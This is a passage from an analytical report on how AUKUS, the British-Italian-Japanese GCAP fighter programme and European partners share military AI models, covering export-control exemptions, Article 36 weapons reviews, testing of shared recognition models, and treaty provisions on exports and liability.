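The three teams also built joint models, flew them on different countries' drones and exchanged updated versions. A force that receives a model this way can use it to recognise targets without having to collect the images and train it. It does not automatically receive the images or a record of the model's errors. The UK Ministry of Defence also referred to sharing "the underpinning data", but did not specify which data were shared.

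The two governments' announcements contain no accuracy figures or false-alarm rates. They also omit how many new examples the retraining used, whether civilian vehicles were present, and who approved an updated model before it flew. The British account mentions "test and evaluation processes" but gives no results. The trial is good evidence that three militaries can move a model between their aircraft quickly, but hardly any evidence that the model was still reliable afterward.

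### From trials to equipment

Further trials followed, including one in February and March 2024 during Project Convergence, a large US Army exercise. Janes reported that drones from all three countries shared airspace while a joint AUKUS team retrained the AI and installed it on them. This time the stated aim was to identify and disable ground targets faster, which brings the software much closer to the use of force.

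The best-known plan for operational use involves the P-8A, an American-built patrol aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping floating listening devices called sonobuoys. According to Nicastro, the three governments announced in December 2023 that they had demonstrated common algorithms for processing data from each country's sonobuoys and would deploy these algorithms on the P-8A and other systems. In August 2024, Greenwalt and Corben's *AUKUS enablers* still described a common surveillance algorithm, apparently the same one, as close to operational. That forecast does not establish that crews rely on the software today.

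Sonobuoy software doesn't attack anything itself, but a P-8A can carry torpedoes and its crew may act on the software's output. Under Buchan's interpretation, the software would probably be a means of warfare, which Australian and British lawyers must review. The American review is narrower, so the Pentagon's lawyers might never examine the same code.

The newest project is also under water. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced that they would develop payloads, such as sensors or weapons, for uncrewed undersea vehicles, along with supporting systems. Under the plan in the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each country first builds its own payloads, which the others can fit to their vehicles, and the three then develop further payloads together. Britain has promised £150 million, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature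 project* (2026). In July Australia awarded A$6.2 million to three firms in a related competition, as reported in Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026).

Deliveries are not due to start until 2027. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published on 2 December 2026, argues that Pillar II has useful mechanisms for cooperation but that people will judge it by what it delivers. It is unclear how much AI the payloads will contain. Gerald Mako calls them AI-enabled in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, but the official fact sheet never uses the term.

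Interchangeable payloads make legal review harder. If each country built one payload and had one type of vehicle, there would be nine combinations, and each government would need evidence about the three that its own navy could use. The planned uses include strike. Radio also travels poorly through seawater, so an operator may be unable to call off a vehicle once it has dived, and a reviewer would have to know what the vehicle does when it loses contact. Mako therefore recommends testing with degraded communications, enemy interference and ambiguous contacts.

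### What the licence exemption changed

Until September 2024, an American firm generally needed State Department approval to send ITAR-controlled software to a British or Australian partner. In December 2023 Congress ordered an exemption, provided that both countries had export controls comparable to American ones. The State Department certified this on 15 August 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026), and the exemption took effect on 1 September as section 126.7 of ITAR.

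The Salisbury Plain trial took place 16 months earlier, so the partners must have exchanged their models under some other authority. The exemption does not cover government programmes that run under separate legal powers, such as many cooperative armaments agreements. It mainly benefits companies, which build most of the equipment.

A transfer qualifies if it meets several conditions, which the US Department of State, in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), restated in the final rule of 30 December 2025:

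- The activity is to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a registered and eligible US exporter, a national government department, or an "Authorized User", meaning a British or Australian organisation that has passed vetting by the governments.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The transfer stays below the values at which Congress must receive notice, and does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
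- The sender follows the standard rules for stating the item's permitted destination.

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users by the time of the final rule. The exemption can also cover classified items. If a British firm builds a product using exempted American data, ITAR still applies to that product, and the firm needs American authorisation to send it to a fourth country.

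The final rule added a second exemption for equipment that supports the three armed forces, including when they are deployed elsewhere. It lets contractors and government departments pass on items for on-site support if those items have already left the United States under a licence or other approval. This is of limited help for AI. If an Australian drone unit is operating from a base in a fourth country and an American firm wants to send it a newly trained model directly from the United States, neither exemption seems to apply. The first covers only transfers within the three partner countries, and the second covers only the onward transfer of earlier exports. The firm would need some other authority to send the model.

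Britain and Australia made matching changes. Squire Patton Boggs lists Britain's Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations), which took effect the same day as the American exemption, and Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, with its accompanying offences taking effect on 1 March 2025. The US Commerce Department separately dropped many licence requirements for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Greenwalt and Corben argue that Australia and Britain had to copy American controls when the three countries could have designed a common system, and that Australia may have imported some of ITAR's known problems along with its benefits.

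### Which AI software and data still need a licence

No entry on the Excluded Technology List mentions AI. The US Department of State published the list with the first version of the exemption in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). It covers military systems and the technical data "directly related" to them. ITAR counts software for a defence article as technical data, so whether a trained model is excluded depends on the system it serves. A model that recognises lorries for an ordinary surveillance drone may be exported without a licence, but one that uses the same technique in an excluded sonar may not.

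The draft list would have excluded certain source code, but the department removed that entry after objections. It also made an exception for drone flight-control and vehicle-management systems, which would otherwise have fallen under the exclusion for missile technology. Both changes help AI projects. The exclusions that still matter most for AI are:

- missile technology under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement among supplier states that also covers some drones;
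- certain underwater equipment, whether or not it is classified;
- classified countermeasures, classified cryptographic equipment and several types of classified electronics, including some for intelligence work;
- design methods, engineering analysis and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified payloads or in secret techniques that make undersea vehicles harder to detect;
- anything in Category XXI, the munitions list's catch-all for items that fit nowhere else, unless the State Department has declared it eligible in writing.

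The last of these could catch a new kind of military AI simply because nobody has written a category for it yet.

An American firm can also need a licence to give advice. One commenter on the rule asked the department about a hypothetical case in which Australia's defence ministry hires an American firm for classified advice on a classified electronic system. The firm would use only Australian information and export no American hardware or data. The department replied that the exemption does not cover such classified services, because the department also controls how firms use American expertise. An engineer who helps an ally tune a model for such a system could be subject to the same rule.

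The State Department found that the list would have excluded about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and Britain over a three-month period. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, a modest delay for a component with a two-year delivery time but a long one for a model that engineers retrain during a flight. The percentage covers all defence trade, including routine spare parts, so it is a poor guide to Pillar II. Greenwalt and Corben argue that the list includes technologies central to AUKUS by design, which would make the share of excluded items higher in advanced projects.

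Britain and Australia keep their own lists. The State Department expects that the three lists will never match perfectly, because each is based on a different country's law. A firm in a three-country project must therefore check an item against the list of each country the item leaves.

Training data face further restrictions. Sonar recordings of a foreign submarine, for example, are often secret intelligence, and the rules on classified information apply to them even when no export licence is needed. The State Department also requires case-by-case review of technology that feeds US signals-intelligence data into certain classified electronic equipment. Mako points out that systems trained on unevenly shared data may behave differently in the same conditions.

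The new undersea project has created pressure to narrow the list. In December 2025 the State Department rejected a complaint that the entry on undersea know-how would disrupt AUKUS work, saying that continued review was needed to protect critical technology. Five months later the ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs linked the project to the list because the payloads that the partners want to build may depend on know-how that the list excludes. The department had published no amendment when the firm wrote on 1 June 2026. The 2024 list applies until a change is published in the Federal Register.

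### Easier transfer is not a legal review

None of the conditions for the licence exemption in section 126.7 concerns accuracy, testing or humanitarian law, and the final rule expressly leaves other legal requirements in place. A British company can receive a targeting model without a licence, but the Ministry of Defence must still conduct an Article 36 review before British forces use it.

The exemption also does not require an American developer to show its failure records to a British reviewer, just as a licence would not require Anduril to show those for Fury.

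The export licensing exemption may remove a check, because the licensing officer is sometimes the only official in the exporting country who looks at a privately funded component. That officer could at least ask what the software was for. Under the exemption, the exporter decides for itself whether a transfer qualifies.

### Three sets of rules for review and testing

| | Australia | Britain | United States |
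|---|---|---|---|
| Basis and scope of the legal review | Article 36: new weapons, means and methods of warfare | Article 36: the same | Pentagon policy: weapons and weapon systems |
| Main rules for military AI | Defence AI Policy, March 2026 | JSP 936, version 1.1, November 2024 | Directive 3000.09, January 2023; President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026 |
| Required human role | No detailed operational standard published | "Appropriate human oversight" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
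| After a change | Reviews of autonomous weapons continue in service | Further legal review if the use or capability changes | Regression tests, which rerun earlier tests to check that safety features still work |

Britain's rules are the broadest of the three in that Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including systems unrelated to weapons. Project teams use it to apply the five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Article 36 review is still required alongside JSP 936, so a team could document its training data perfectly under JSP 936 and still build a system that a lawyer must reject.

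The American directive is narrower, since it deals with autonomy in weapons, but it is more specific about testing. It calls for realistic trials against an adaptive adversary and new tests after software changes. A recognition model used only to advise a surveillance crew would mostly fall outside it.

Australia's policy has three requirements: lawfulness, which includes Article 36 reviews, adherence to values-based principles, and controls in proportion to the risk. According to an article on The Cove, these do not yet give commanders a usable standard. In its hypothetical example, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's model and asks the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" No published Australian doctrine settles the question, and according to the article, Australian commanders in practice follow whatever standard the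 partner has built into the tool. This is one practitioner's account, not official policy. If it is accurate, limits set by an Australian reviewer in Canberra may never reach the officer who needs them. Coalition rules of engagement complicate matters further.

The same article describes Australia's diplomatic position on human control as permissive and close to that of its AUKUS partners. In September 2025, 42 states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control". Australia did not join them and has instead sponsored working papers with Britain and the United States. British defence policy does use that phrase, but it makes the amount of human involvement depend on the context. The three governments can therefore agree on a paper in Geneva and still give their crews different instructions.

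AUKUS appears to have no public standard for testing military AI. Mako writes that the three countries approve the software in autonomous systems differently, and warns that joint equipment could cause friction unless they align their approaches. The fact sheet on the undersea project promises "shared standards", but does not specify whether these will cover the reliability of AI or only matters such as connectors and data formats. The joint teams in 2023 must have agreed on some way of testing their models. A classified standard may exist, but even with a common test, each government would choose its own pass mark.

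### Why a partner's test result may not carry over

Suppose British engineers test a recognition model and find that it detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. These figures are invented, but one partner might send another results like these. An Australian commander who receives an alert needs to know how likely the vehicle is to be military, which also depends on how many of the vehicles in the area are military.

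| Share of vehicles that are military | Correct alerts per 10,000 vehicles | False alerts per 10,000 vehicles | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |

In the middle row, 500 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, and the model finds 475 of them. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,500 civilian vehicles, which adds 190 false alerts. So 475 of 665 alerts are correct, or about 71 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the vehicles are military, the model finds 95 of 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of 293 alerts are then correct, or about 32 per cent. This share falls because there are far more civilian vehicles for every military one, even though the model's error rates are the same.

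Test ranges can hide this problem. Every ground vehicle the UK Ministry of Defence named in its account of the 2023 trial was a military type. On a range where half the vehicles were military, this model's alerts would be right 98 per cent of the time, which would probably impress the observers. For even 71 per cent of its alerts to be right in the area where 1 per cent of vehicles are military, the model's false-flag rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

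The calculation also optimistically assumes that the two error rates stay the same in a new place. Australia has different lorries, harsher light and redder soil. If the false-flag rate rose to 4 per cent there, only about 19 per cent of alerts would be correct in the 1 per cent case.

### What each partner would have to retest

Australia and the United States could still use some of the British work. They could check that the file they received is the one Britain tested, and reproduce the British scores on a shared set of images. They would not need to repeat every laboratory experiment, but they would have to gather the evidence about their own equipment and surroundings themselves.

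Australia would have to test the model on pictures from its own drones' cameras, taken at the heights its crews fly and over terrain like that of the planned operation. The pictures would need to include many local civilian vehicles, including those most easily mistaken for military ones. Australian engineers would then estimate what share of vehicles are likely to be military and set the confidence score at which the model raises an alert. They would also have to find out whether a crew can spot a false alert in the time available. The legal reviewer could use these results to decide where, and for what purposes, Australian forces may use the model.

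The United States would need the same evidence for its own sensors and aircraft. If it built the model into an autonomous weapon, it would also have to meet the testing and approval requirements of Directive 3000.09. A British or Australian Article 36 review would not satisfy those requirements.

Britain too would have to test the model after a partner changed it and sent it back, because its earlier results would describe a version British forces no longer had. A model that learns to recognise a new vehicle can become worse at recognising old ones, an effect machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

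Retraining in flight leaves only minutes for all this. Each country could keep a set of test images and have a computer run every new version on them before a drone switches over. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to Fury's trials, a version that wrongly flagged none of about 750 civilian images would support a false-alarm rate below 0.4 per cent, and a computer can run that many very quickly. But the images must come from a place similar to where the drone is flying, and they must not have been used to train the model. A force that has just moved to an unfamiliar area may not have such images yet. It would then be safer to keep the older, tested version for anything that could lead to an attack, and to use the new one only to suggest where a person should look.

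## The British, Italian and Japanese fighter: one agency, three legal systems

Britain, Italy and Japan are designing a combat aircraft together. Unlike the AUKUS partners, they have created an international organisation to run the work. It can sign contracts, own property and bring court cases in its own name. It has no power to approve a weapon for any of the three air forces, so each government still has to conduct its own legal review.

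### The programme, and what is known of its AI

Britain, Italy and Japan want their new stealth fighter in service from 2035. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (GCAP), signed in Tokyo on 14 December 2023 and published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, created the GCAP International Government Organisation (GIGO). GIGO's steering committee, with equal numbers of representatives from each country, directs the organisation. Its agency, headquartered in Britain, manages the programme day to day and places the contracts.

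The main contractor is Edgewing, a joint venture of Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the Society of Japanese Aerospace Companies own the Japanese partner (Chavez, 2026, *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane*). On 3 July 2026 the agency awarded Edgewing a £4.6 billion contract to finish the concept and assessment phase and continue with detailed design. The contract runs to the end of 2027 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026, *Signing of a Contract between the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) International*). The three countries had waited months for Britain to find its share of the funding, and a £686 million stop-gap contract had kept the firms working until the end of June (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*).

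Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026) describes the company as the aircraft's "design authority", meaning the body that is responsible for a design and controls changes to it. Edgewing or its suppliers will therefore hold much of the evidence that a legal reviewer needs. Kington expects Edgewing to award further contracts to separate three-country groups for electronics and propulsion. The electronics group will probably matter most for AI because it handles the sensors. Edgewing is still building its engineering organisation. In October, West (2026) reported in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* that the first of three planned sites had opened, with the British and Japanese ones due in the following months.

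There is little official information about the fighter's AI. In *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract*, the UK government says that the aircraft will use AI and work alongside "autonomous systems", but names no function for the AI. The government also credits AI with speeding up design, testing and production, but software that helps an engineer shape a wing raises few of the questions raised by software for choosing a target.

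More is known about the drones. Group Captain Bill Sanders, who leads the British requirements team, wants the fighter to work with any Collaborative Combat Aircraft and to carry any weapon that the three partners, NATO or the United States use. Sanders argued in Kington's *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open* (2025) that a force quickly uses up its own stocks in a war and must be able to use its allies' stocks. Douglas Barrie, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, expected Britain, Italy and Japan each to own different drones. Britain has since set aside £300 million to begin developing a drone.

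This open design gives the lawyers more to do. A bay that can hold any American weapon could probably hold an American cluster bomb, which all three partners have renounced by treaty. Each drone will also have its own autonomy software. If the fighter's software can pass targets to a drone, a reviewer has to examine the two together. The head of Eurofighter told Kington that adapting a fighter to different drones for different customers could be costly. Those combinations would also multiply the test evidence that reviewers need.

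### What the convention gives a weapons reviewer

The convention does not mention Article 36, humanitarian law or AI, and none of its 67 articles assigns a weapons review to anyone. However, Article 61 requires the parties to implement the convention "in accordance with applicable international law", which confirms that their existing duties continue.

Under Article 11, the agency must meet the parties' requirements "whilst maintaining compliance with all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". This wording is broad enough to include a national rule that no weapon enters service without a legal review. But a duty to comply with such a rule would not empower the agency to apply it, so the agency could not declare that a weapon had passed.

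One of the agency's tasks under Article 12 is to coordinate and manage airworthiness and qualification "in support of national regulations and requirements". Airworthiness means that an aircraft is safe to fly, and qualification means that it meets its specification. A fighter could satisfy both and still contain targeting software that a lawyer has to reject, for example because the specification set no limit on misidentifying civilian vehicles.

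The airworthiness arrangement would still be a sensible model for weapons reviews. The agency could gather test results and failure records once, and the three national reviewers could each draw their own conclusions. This would not need an amendment, because Article 12 allows the governments to give the agency further tasks through the steering committee.

GIGO has no Article 36 duty because only states can join Additional Protocol I. All three partners have joined it. They are paying for the fighter and setting its requirements through GIGO, which acts "on behalf of the Parties", so they could not easily argue that only GIGO or Edgewing was developing the weapon. Their duty has already begun, since Article 36 applies from the study stage. This is a good time to involve reviewers because the July contract covers the aircraft's key requirements, and a lawyer who wants a record of every target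 recommendation, or a switch that disables a function, can ask for it before engineers build the software.

Reviewers in the three countries have better access to evidence than a foreign buyer of Fury would. Article 5 commits the parties to support transfers among themselves of all items and information "generated within the GCAP". An Italian reviewer who wants failure records from a British laboratory can therefore invoke the treaty, although the commitment is subject to national law and security interests. The commitment may not cover a model that a company trained on secret national data before bringing it into the programme.

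Under Article 23 of the convention, financial auditors from each country may examine all the agency's documents on activities in which that country participates, so that they can report to their parliament. No article gives the same access to the government lawyers who review weapons. They would have to rely on Article 5, on their delegation to the steering committee, or on one of the many "further arrangements" to which the convention leaves its details.

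### If three reviewers disagree

Britain, whose policies came up in the Fury and AUKUS cases, has documented its practice in public more fully than Italy or Japan. But Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for AI in defence research and development, under which higher-risk projects face a legal and policy check as well as a technical one. Japan has also told the United Nations that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

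The three countries could examine the same software and properly reach different answers, because each country's reviewer considers how its own forces expect to use a weapon. Japan describes its defence policy as "exclusively national defense-oriented" in the *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026), adopted by its National Security Council. Its air force might want the fighter mainly to intercept aircraft over the sea, while Britain might also plan to strike ground targets far from home. Software that is reliable enough for intercepting aircraft may be unfit for striking ground targets.

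Suppose Edgewing delivers a model that identifies objects and ranks them as targets. Britain approves it for air and ground targets if a pilot authorises each attack. Italy approves it only for air targets, because the test data contain too few examples from cities. Japan accepts both uses but requires the pilot to confirm a target on a second sensor before the fighter passes it to a drone. Each state has done what Article 36 requires. No state's decision binds the others, and the convention gives the steering committee no power to overrule any of them.

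The partners could build one version that complies with all three restrictions. They would have only one set of software to test and update, but Britain would lose a ground-attack function that its own lawyers had approved. That would be hard to reconcile with the convention's preamble, which lists "national sovereignty and freedom of action" among the programme's aims. Alternatively, each country could have its own settings. Article 12 seems to provide for this, because it lets the agency place contracts for "single or dual nation requirements" when a party asks. The article does not specify who pays for them, so the partners would have to settle that in a further arrangement. Each country's settings would also need fresh tests after every major update.

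National settings would not fully separate the three air forces in a joint operation. A British fighter might label a lorry as a missile launcher and send that label over a data link to an Italian one. The Italian pilot could then attack, relying on a model that Italy had not cleared for ground targets and had switched off on its own aircraft. An Italian reviewer who examined only the software on Italian aircraft would miss this problem. To prevent such an attack, the shared message would have to include the identity of the software that produced the label, and the Italian rules of engagement would have to restrict how pilots use such labels.

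A refusal by one reviewer does the most damage late in the programme. If Japan rejected a core function in 2034, it could not easily buy a replacement before the planned service date, and its partners might resist paying to redesign software they had already approved. A joint technical file and regular meetings between the three legal teams would not guarantee agreement, but they would reveal differences early, when a change would mean rewriting a requirement rather than redesigning software.

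### Does each partner have a veto over exports?

The partners also need foreign buyers, and the convention's preamble calls exports important to the programme's "economic and political success". Under Article 50, each party must support "to the maximum extent possible" another's plan to export GCAP items or information to a country outside the convention. That support must comply with the supporting party's legal obligations and take into account its direct national security interests. If a party has concerns about a sale, all three must begin high-level consultations "without undue delay" to exchange their assessments and find a solution.

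Article 51 requires a common mechanism to make exports easier. The agency runs it under the steering committee's supervision, but only "to the extent permitted by the Parties' national laws". The mechanism must also respect the parties' arms-control commitments and treaties, including the Arms Trade Treaty, which all three have joined.

These provisions give no partner a formal veto over exports. The words "shall support" put the burden on the objecting government, and blocking a sale merely to help a rival product would probably breach the treaty. But a partner can still stop a sale if the aircraft contains parts or technology that need its export licence. No article obliges it to grant a licence against its own law. The consultations also have no deadline, vote or arbitrator, so a customer with an offer from another manufacturer might give up waiting.

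This practical veto is strong if the buyer needs a component that only one partner country makes, and weaker if the others can replace it. A partner that controls part of the code or the training data might also exert influence years after the sale by refusing to license a software update. The convention's promise of support covers information as well as equipment, so the other two could object to such a refusal, but again only through consultation.

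### Japan's rules are looser, except for this fighter

Japan severely restricted arms exports for decades, and its rules are the most likely source of a dispute. Until April 2026, it could generally export finished military equipment only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping, though GCAP had a special exemption. Since 21 April, it can in principle export any finished equipment, including fighters and submarines, but it still examines each case. The Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) sets out the old and new rules side by side.

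Japan can export weapons only to countries that have signed an agreement with it to use them consistently with the UN Charter. The Japanese government counted 17 such countries in April, including the United States, India, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. *Understanding the Relaxation of Japan's Defence Export Rules*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that Japan signed an agreement with Canada in January. The commitment mainly concerns when a country may use force. It does not require a buyer to review the fighter's software or to show that its pilots can distinguish civilians from soldiers.

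GCAP now faces stricter export rules than other Japanese weapons. Japan does not normally send arms to a country where it judges that combat is taking place as part of an armed conflict, but it can make an exception for its own security needs. The *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2026), also from the National Security Council, allow no such exception for finished GCAP products. Their export also needs approval from the full Cabinet, in addition to the four-minister security meeting that examines other weapons. In March, Chavez had reported that the coming overhaul might allow exports of the fighter to countries at war. The overhaul allowed such exports for other weapons in special circumstances, but kept the ban for the fighter.

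The ban does not appear to stop Japan from supplying Britain or Italy if either is at war. The sentence in the guidelines has no exception for partners, but the government's table applies the ban only to third parties and separately permits weapons transfers to partner countries.

The rules are less clear when Britain assembles a fighter with Japanese parts and sells it to a country that is at war or later goes to war. Japan treats parts separately from finished products. Its general principles normally require a recipient government to get Japan's consent before passing equipment or technology to anyone else. The guidelines relax this requirement for some parts, including those for a supply chain that another government leads, but in principle keep it for items of high technical sensitivity. An advanced sensor or a recognition model would probably fall into that category. When deciding whether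 to consent, Japan examines the destination, the end user and its own security. The paragraph on consent does not repeat the absolute ban on transfers to countries in combat, so Japan may have more discretion over a British sale than over one of its own.

Prior consent also covers "extra-purpose use", which could matter a good deal for AI because engineers can copy a model trained for the fighter's radar into a drone or a ground-based missile system within days. If the model counts as Japanese technology, Britain may need Japan's agreement for the new use even if the software never leaves Britain. The legal reviewer would also have to consider an old model in a new weapon, and test results from the fighter might no longer apply.

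The Japanese restrictions may change again before the fighter is built. RUSI notes that those that remain are largely at the discretion of the prime minister and Cabinet, and need no prior vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The government notifies the Diet after approving an arms export. A prospective buyer in 2026 therefore cannot know which rule Japan will apply when deliveries begin.

### Britain's licence for software and technology

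Britain has made transfers within the programme easier through an open general licence, a standing permission that registered exporters can use without applying for each shipment. The UK government's *Open General Licence (Global Combat Air Programme)* (2024) took effect in August 2024. Only contractors approved by the partner nations could use it, and each needed an eligibility letter from the Ministry of Defence. It covered many military and dual-use items for designing, testing and using the aircraft, but excluded complete aircraft, complete drones and components specially designed for drones.

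The 2024 licence also excluded software for "developing or updating software embedded in military weapon systems", along with the related source code. This exclusion was narrow for conventional equipment, but it could have covered the tools engineers use to retrain an AI model or install a new version. A firm might therefore have needed an individual licence for the work a shared model requires most often.

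On 9 September 2026 Britain revoked that licence and issued a new one. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters, *NTE 2026/19* (2026), the new licence covers specified goods, software and technology needed for the programme, from development, testing and evaluation through to use and disposal. The notice does not list the exclusions, so it is unclear whether weapon software is still excluded. A firm that wants to send retraining tools to Turin would have to check the licence itself.

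The new version extends the permission to supply-chain nations outside the partnership. The 2024 licence already had a category for supply-chain nations, but it contained only Britain, Italy and Japan. Extra suppliers could complicate a legal review. For instance, if a firm in a fourth country labels the training images, a reviewer may need to know who instructed the labellers and how they treated uncertain cases.

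The licence also allows limited, authorised activities involving observer nations. Canada became the first observer in July. AIN's *Canada Joins GCAP Fighter Program as First Observer Nation* (2026) reported that the status gives it "enhanced insight" into the programme's governance, capabilities and industrial arrangements. Canada has not joined the convention, and joining would need the consent of all three parties, so it cannot use Article 5 to obtain information. If it uses its access to consider buying the fighter, its own Article 36 duty may begin, as the Dutch duty may have with the American drones. It would then have to ask for test evidence without a partner's treaty rights.

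### Who pays for GIGO's mistakes?

Article 54 of the convention places "international liability arising from the activities of the GIGO" on the organisation alone, including liability for acts by agency staff and steering committee members in the performance of their duties. Under Article 55, GIGO must also indemnify a party for certain losses, including compensation the party has had to pay for injury or damage arising from negligence or wilful misconduct by those same people.

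The promise of indemnity is partly circular, because Article 18 requires the parties to fund GIGO, so they would share any loss it repaid. Suppose Italy paid £90 million to victims of such negligence and GIGO repaid all of it. If the three countries contributed equally to the repayment, each would bear £30 million, including Italy. The convention leaves the form of the contributions to a further arrangement, and the actual split could differ.

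An unlawful strike by an air force falls outside the natural meaning of Article 54. GIGO's activities are managing the programme, placing contracts and supporting the aircraft through to disposal, not choosing targets or commanding pilots. If an Italian crew deliberately attacked civilians, nothing in the convention would make that operation an activity of the agency, and the act would be Italy's under the ordinary law of state responsibility, even if GIGO had bought every component of the aircraft.

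Article 54 also cannot cancel the rights of a country that never accepted it, because a treaty binds only its parties. A state whose citizens died could still bring a claim against Italy. The parties seem to have foreseen this risk, since Article 55 indemnifies them for losses caused by the same liability that Article 54 exempts them from. The indemnity would be pointless if no outsider could ever succeed against them.

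GIGO itself could in principle share responsibility for a strike. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations contain a rule on aid or assistance similar to the one for states. A claimant might invoke it if GIGO knowingly kept arranging updates for unlawful missions.

Responsibility for a defect in the shared software is harder to assign, because any of several bodies may have caused it. The table below assumes that a fighter has destroyed a civilian aircraft and that the government whose air force flew the fighter has paid compensation.

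| Cause of the error | Possible claim under the convention | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The steering committee negligently approved a requirement that ignored civil aircraft signals | Indemnity from GIGO under Article 55 | The paying state's own delegates may have approved the requirement |
| An Edgewing engineer made a coding mistake | A contract claim by GIGO against Edgewing | Article 55 covers agency staff and committee members, and the engineer is neither |
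| The agency ignored test failures when it accepted the software | Indemnity from GIGO under Article 55 | The state must show that this negligence caused the loss, and its own reviewer may have seen the same results |
| The air force used the software outside its approved limits | Probably none | The decision belonged to the air force |

The first case is the most specific to joint development. The steering committee sets the programme's requirements, and the agency turns them into technical specifications for industry, so Edgewing could build exactly what the contract demanded and still deliver dangerous software. The state that paid compensation could then reasonably argue that its loss arose from negligence within GIGO. But a bad outcome would not by itself establish negligence, and the state's partners could answer that every AI system makes some errors, that the three governments knowingly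 accepted the error rate, and that the state's own reviewer approved the aircraft.

Such an error would not necessarily breach humanitarian law either, although other rules on civil aircraft could still apply. Article 55 might help, because it covers compensation that a party has had to pay and does not depend on a finding that the strike was a war crime. A voluntary payment to the families would be a weaker basis for a claim, since the article refers to a loss from "having to compensate" someone.

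Victims would have difficulty suing GIGO directly. Article 28 gives the organisation immunity from legal process and makes its archives inviolable, so a court could not order it to hand over specifications or test records unless it agreed. The immunity has exceptions for some contract disputes, for counterclaims and for accidents involving a vehicle "or other mode of transport" that GIGO owns or that someone operates on its behalf. The accident exception might cover a prototype that crashed into a house during trials, but it would not cover a combat mission, because the air force would be flying the aircraft on its own behalf.

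When GIGO keeps its immunity, Article 60 requires the steering committee to deal with an outsider's claim and settle it "if the claim is justified". The committee would therefore judge a complaint about requirements it may have approved itself. The convention provides no independent panel or appeal for such claims.

The governments cannot go to court either, because Article 57 requires them to settle disputes about the convention by consultation. For an indemnity, Article 56 adds only "good faith discussions". Contractors have more recourse, since Article 58 provides for conciliation and, whenever possible, an arbitration clause in each contract. Edgewing might get a binding ruling on an unpaid invoice, but Italy could not get one on whether GIGO should repay the compensation for a destroyed airliner. A dissatisfied partner could leave the programme, normally on 12 months' notice after consultations.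 If Italy left, Article 66 would preserve outstanding legal claims, but Italy would still have to negotiate them with the same two governments.

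## The European export agreement and its 20 per cent rule

If one partner in the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme objects to a sale, the treaty provides only for consultation. France, Germany and Spain have more detailed rules for their joint weapons, and Britain joined them in December 2025. Under their Agreement on Defence Export Controls, a country whose contribution makes up at most 20 per cent of a weapon's price normally lets the country exporting the finished product decide who may buy it. Price is an awkward measure for AI, because software can cost very little and still determine what a weapon attacks.

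### From Debré-Schmidt to the 2021 treaty

France and Germany made their first arrangement on exporting jointly produced military equipment on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019). Under the arrangement, named after defence ministers Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, neither country was supposed to veto the other's exports of the equipment it covered. *What does UK’s accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls mean*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that this framework was too weak in practice to prevent vetoes.

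One country's export ban can disrupt its partners' sales. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while France continued its sales. In February 2019, French media reported that Germany had blocked the export of Meteor, a long-range air-to-air missile made by the European company MBDA. Two of MBDA's German subsidiaries made key components, and Defense Mirror's *France Upset as Germany Blocks Meteor Missile Export to Saudi Arabia* cited an estimate of $1 billion for the contract. Janes reported that French suppliers facing the same controls had to look for substitute parts or risk cancelling orders.

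Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, asked Berlin to exempt the Eurofighter and Tornado jets, which also contain German parts, from its ban on arms exports to Saudi Arabia. His German counterpart, Heiko Maas, kept the ban and said that any later decision would depend on the war in Yemen, according to Shephard Media's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban*. A state that objects to a war may understandably not want its components used in it, but Germany has not been consistently strict. The Brussels research institute GRIP (2026) notes that Germany has blocked exports of several jointly produced systems, yet controversial recipients have still received German-made arms in recent years.

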